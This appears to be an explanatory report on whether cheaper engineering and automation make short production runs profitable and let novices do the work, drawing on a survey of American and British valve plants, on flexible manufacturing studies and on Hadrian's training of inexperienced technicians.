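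Old production records can also replace some of the tests. GHTF allows firms to base part of a validation on them, but warns that pass/fail records are usually not enough. A shop that saves every measurement now could have less to test later, and AI could search those files cheaply. Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling Guideline* has separate sections on manual processes and on sampling at low volumes, so at least one large customer expects suppliers to work this way.

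Simulation is a weaker substitute for testing, because all three systems look for evidence from the process that will actually make the parts.

Rule changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly reduced duplicate work. VDA QMC's *VDA 2 Yellow Volume* (2025), the German car industry's counterpart to PPAP, replaced its Excel templates with an online tool, and the industry says it is open to merging the two procedures. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced a joint American and German manual for capability studies in July 2026. AIAG expects suppliers to need less training and to stop running parallel systems, but doesn't mention smaller samples. In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its quality rules for medical device makers with ISO 13485.

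The European counterpart of Revision C, the edition that ended the exemption for one-off orders, came out in January 2025 and added work for short runs of aircraft parts. Quality Magazine expects a full revision of the main aerospace quality standard in 2027 and a new automotive standard 12 to 18 months after the 2026 edition of ISO 9001, the general standard on which both are based.

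## Did earlier engineering software make short runs pay, and did novices do the work?

Proto Labs made short runs of moulded parts profitable by automating mould design, but its history is weak evidence about who does the work in an ordinary machine shop. Valve factories are better evidence. Between 1997 and 2002, American valve plants halved their machine setup times and made parts in much smaller batches, but most of their managers said that operators came to need more skill. Today a company called Hadrian does hire beginners for automated factories that make varied parts, but they mostly work on the steps before and after machining.

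### Valve plants between 1997 and 2002

Making a valve mostly means cutting threads and boring holes in a piece of metal. *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2005) surveyed 212 American valve plants with more than 20 employees, about half of those eligible. Each manager looked up how long it took in 1997 and 2002 to set up, run and inspect the product the plant had made most over the previous five years. *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) later added 55 British plants for comparison.

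| Median time | US, 1997 | US, 2002 | UK, 1997 | UK, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, per batch | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Run, per valve | 15 min | 10 min | 30 min | 25 min |
| Inspection, per valve | 10 min | 8 min | 6 min | 5 min |

The median batch at the American plants fell from 150 valves to 68. In the standard model of batch sizes, halving the set-up cost should shrink the best batch size by only 29%, to about 106. Something else must have reduced batch sizes further, such as custom orders or customers wanting smaller, more frequent deliveries.

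Because the batches shrank so much, set-up time per valve barely changed. At the 1997 medians, 1,000 valves took about seven set-ups and 20 hours of set-up work, compared with about 15 set-ups and 22 hours at the 2002 medians. The calculation is rough because the set-up times are for each plant's main product and the batch sizes are for the whole plant.

A small batch can also be part of a long run. A plant can make the same valve in batches of 68 for ten years, and the product it makes most is likely to have a long run. Custom orders are better evidence of short runs. A quarter of the American plants said that the share of orders they filled straight from their catalogue had fallen, and 13% said it had risen. The industry was therefore moving towards shorter runs, although most plants reported no change.

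### Was it the software?

The machines changed along with the software. By 2002, computer-controlled machines were easier to program, and the best could cut a part from five directions without anyone stopping to reposition it. At one plant, a typical product needed seven machines in 1980 and only two in 2002, which saved a set-up for each machine no longer needed.

Bartel and colleagues measured machine quality by the number of machines used per product. Where that number fell, the typical improvement cut about an hour and a half from a five-hour set-up. The measure can't separate easier programming from better hardware.

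Three-dimensional design software is a cleaner test of the effect of cheaper engineering labour, because it is used for design rather than machining. About 39% of the American plants adopted it during the five years, and it had no detectable effect on set-up, run or inspection times. But plants that adopted it were about 16 percentage points more likely to report a falling share of catalogue orders. For plants that bought a new computer-controlled machine, the figure was 13 points.

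That pattern fits the idea that cheap design makes custom work profitable even when production gets no faster. The causation could also run the other way, because a plant that has already decided to make custom valves has a good reason to buy design software. American plants had a strong motive to make custom valves, since production of standard valves was moving to low-wage countries. Bartel and colleagues found that plants with more custom work in 1997 were no more likely to buy new machines afterwards. That makes one form of bias less likely, but it doesn't show what the managers were planning.

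The researchers didn't ask what the equipment cost, so nobody can work out a break-even run length from the survey. The drill jig gives some idea of what faster set-ups are worth. With interest, trials and an hour's set-up for every ten castings, it broke even at 160 castings. Halving the set-up cost would lower that to 143, while making the design free would lower it to 114. Or, with the set-up cost halved, the shop could accept orders of five castings instead of ten and still break even at 160.

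### Flexible factories in the 1980s

Flexible manufacturing systems were an earlier attempt to make small batches profitable. A central computer coordinates several machine tools and assigns operations to them. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, a survey of 253 facilities from the late 1980s, found rapid exponential growth in Western Europe, Japan and the United States, and predicted that such factories would soon be widespread. Only 6% of American valve-making plants had a flexible system in 1990, and a third did by 2002.

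Having flexible manufacturing systems didn't guarantee short runs. In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), Jaikumar compared 35 of these systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The average American system made 10 kinds of part and about 1,700 of each a year, while the average Japanese system made 93 kinds and about 260 of each. The equipment was broadly similar, but engineers with degrees made up more than 40% of the workforce at the Japanese firms, compared with 8% at the American firms.

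Similarly, in the valve survey, plants that adopted a flexible system between 1997 and 2002 were 22 percentage points less likely than others to report a shift away from catalogue orders. Bartel and colleagues call this result unexpected and don't explain it. These plants may have used flexible equipment to make a few products in volume, the practice Jaikumar had criticised.

### What the operators had to know

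More than half of the American managers said that programming, problem-solving and knowledge of cutting tools had each become more important for machine operators over five years. Managers who had introduced at least one new kind of computer-based production equipment were 29 percentage points more likely than other managers to report a greater need for programming skills, and 25 points more likely to report a greater need for knowledge of cutting tools. These are managers' opinions, and nobody tested the operators.

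In the combined American and British data, new computer-controlled machines raised the demand for skill, but new design software had no significant effect on any of the five skills surveyed. So the operator's job apparently stayed much the same when only the design work changed.

Only 5% of the American plants required an apprenticeship, and most asked for a high-school diploma. They trained people after hiring them, and by 2002 nearly three quarters offered formal technical training. Plants that introduced this training during the five years cut their set-up times by about 42% more than similar plants that didn't, a larger effect than the typical improvement in machines. Some of this effect may reflect better management, since a plant that starts a training programme is probably making other improvements too.

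An operator's skill matters most during set-up. One plant manager told the researchers that this skill was very important even on brand-new machines. Someone has to mount the fixture, load the right cutters, enter the part's exact position into the machine, make a first part and correct any faults. After that, a novice may only need to load parts and press a button.

One valve plant gave the researchers its records for 331 products. The median set-up took 495 minutes, and the median run took 46 minutes for the whole batch. A novice who could only tend the machine while it was cutting would have less than an hour of work in a typical nine-hour job.

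Some evidence, however, suggests that operators needed less skill. On their visits, Bartel and colleagues heard that some operators programmed the machines while others simply ran them. They also heard that the controls now solved machining problems so well that operators needed less creative knowledge of tools. A shop with long enough batches could therefore keep one or two experts for set-ups and hire novices for the rest of the work.

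AI may also reverse part of the trend, because much of the new skill was programming. In the 1970s, specialists wrote the programs away from the machine and the operator ran them from a punched tape. As programming got easier, it moved to the operator, and AI may now move it off the shop floor again. According to Fortune (2025), programming one part took the American manufacturer MSP from 90 minutes to a whole day, and its three or so programmers were a bottleneck before the company turned to AI. If AI writes the programs, operators will need less programming skill than the valve plants wanted, but someone will still have to notice when a cutter is worn or a casting has moved in its clamp.

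### How many novices one machinist can keep busy

Suppose a machinist takes S hours to set up a job, and a novice then takes t hours to make each of the q parts in the batch. If the machinist does nothing but set-ups, the number of novices one machinist can keep busy is

q × t / S

The drill jig takes an hour to set up and 15 minutes a part to use.

| Castings per batch | Novices per machinist, one-hour set-up | Novices per machinist, half-hour set-up |
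|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In batches of four, the shop needs as many hours from the machinist as from the novice. Cheap design could make such small jobs worth tooling up for, but the shop could still be short of machinists. A faster jig also raises the number of machinist hours needed for each novice hour. If drilling takes 10 minutes instead of 15, each casting costs less, but in batches of ten one machinist can keep only 1.7 novices busy instead of 2.5.

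Based on the valve plants' median figures, one person doing set-ups could have kept about 12 machine operators busy in 1997 and fewer than eight in 2002. Software and better machines had halved the time each set-up took, but batch sizes had also halved and each valve took less time to cut.

Repetition can solve part of this problem. A shop that makes 160 identical castings in batches of ten mounts the same jig 16 times, so a novice could learn to do it from pictures after watching the machinist once or twice. If the shop does 16 different jobs of ten castings each, both the set-up and its faults are new every time. Small batches of a familiar part therefore suit novices much better than short runs of unfamiliar ones, even with the same number of set-ups.

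### Hadrian's technicians

Hadrian, which makes aerospace and defence parts in the United States, is trying to make unfamiliar parts with inexperienced workers. In an interview published by a16z, one of Hadrian's investors, founder Chris Power describes an "abstract factory" that should be able to make almost any part in two weeks, as long as it can handle the material. Contrary Research lists quoting, programming, machining and inspection among the tasks Hadrian's software covers.

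Hadrian (2026) says it designed the system so that technicians with limited manufacturing experience can reach full productivity within 30 days. By comparison, the machinist apprenticeship in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Newly minted Lab machinists ready to support research* takes four years. But the two groups learn different jobs. A new technician at Hadrian typically joins a team that handles everything before and after machining, according to the job advertisement *Factory Technician*. The tasks are:

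- cutting raw metal to size on an automatic bandsaw
- assembling cutting tools and measuring them before they go into a machine
- marking serial numbers on finished parts
- shipping, receiving and visual inspection
- making small corrections to parts by hand

Hadrian looks for experienced people to set up and run its machines. *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators* (2026), an advertisement from May, asks for machining experience and lists duties that include loading tools, fixtures and programs and checking tolerances. In an earlier advertisement, Hadrian declined to guarantee new technicians a move to other production teams in their first year. Some may well move up later, since *Training Specialist* describes the company's training programme as an in-house trade school meant to pass on experienced colleagues' unwritten knowledge.

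One of the beginners' tasks does shorten the machinist's set-up. In many small shops, the person who sets up the machine also assembles and measures the cutting tools. If that takes 20 minutes of an hour's set-up, giving it to a novice at a separate bench cuts the machinist's set-up to 40 minutes. The machinist can then keep 3.75 novices busy on batches of ten castings, instead of 2.5. The novice at the bench needs to learn only one set of tools and measurements, whatever the part.

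The think tank American Compass gives the fullest account of the training, based on interviews with Hadrian. New technicians spend their first 30 days rotating through the main stations and taking classes in subjects such as measuring and reading drawings. They start at $18 to $20 an hour. Hadrian hired 45 technicians from 893 applicants in 2025, so its results may not apply to a firm that has to take whoever applies.

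A full-time staff of 11 trains them. Assuming each trainer costs $100,000 a year and spends all their time on new hires, training costs about $24,000 for each of the 45 hires. The trainers also teach existing staff, so the true figure is lower. It should fall further because the company now hires 10 to 20 technicians a month at its new factory in Mesa, Arizona, though it also plans to double the training team.

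Hadrian spreads this cost over everything a technician works on, whereas the shop with the drill jig has to recover the cost of its instructions from one kind of casting. Hadrian spreads the cost of its equipment the same way. ABC15's *Hadrian opens huge automated military, aerospace products factory in East Valley* reports a cost of $200 million and an expected 350 jobs for the Mesa factory, or about $570,000 a job. Over ten years, that is $57,000 a year per job, more than the roughly $40,000 a new technician earns. A factory like this has to stay busy to pay for itself, even if each order is small.

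Outside reports confirm that the Mesa factory is producing parts. There seem to be no independent figures for scrap, output per worker, typical batch sizes or how many technicians go on to set up machines, so the company is the only source for the claim of full productivity within 30 days.
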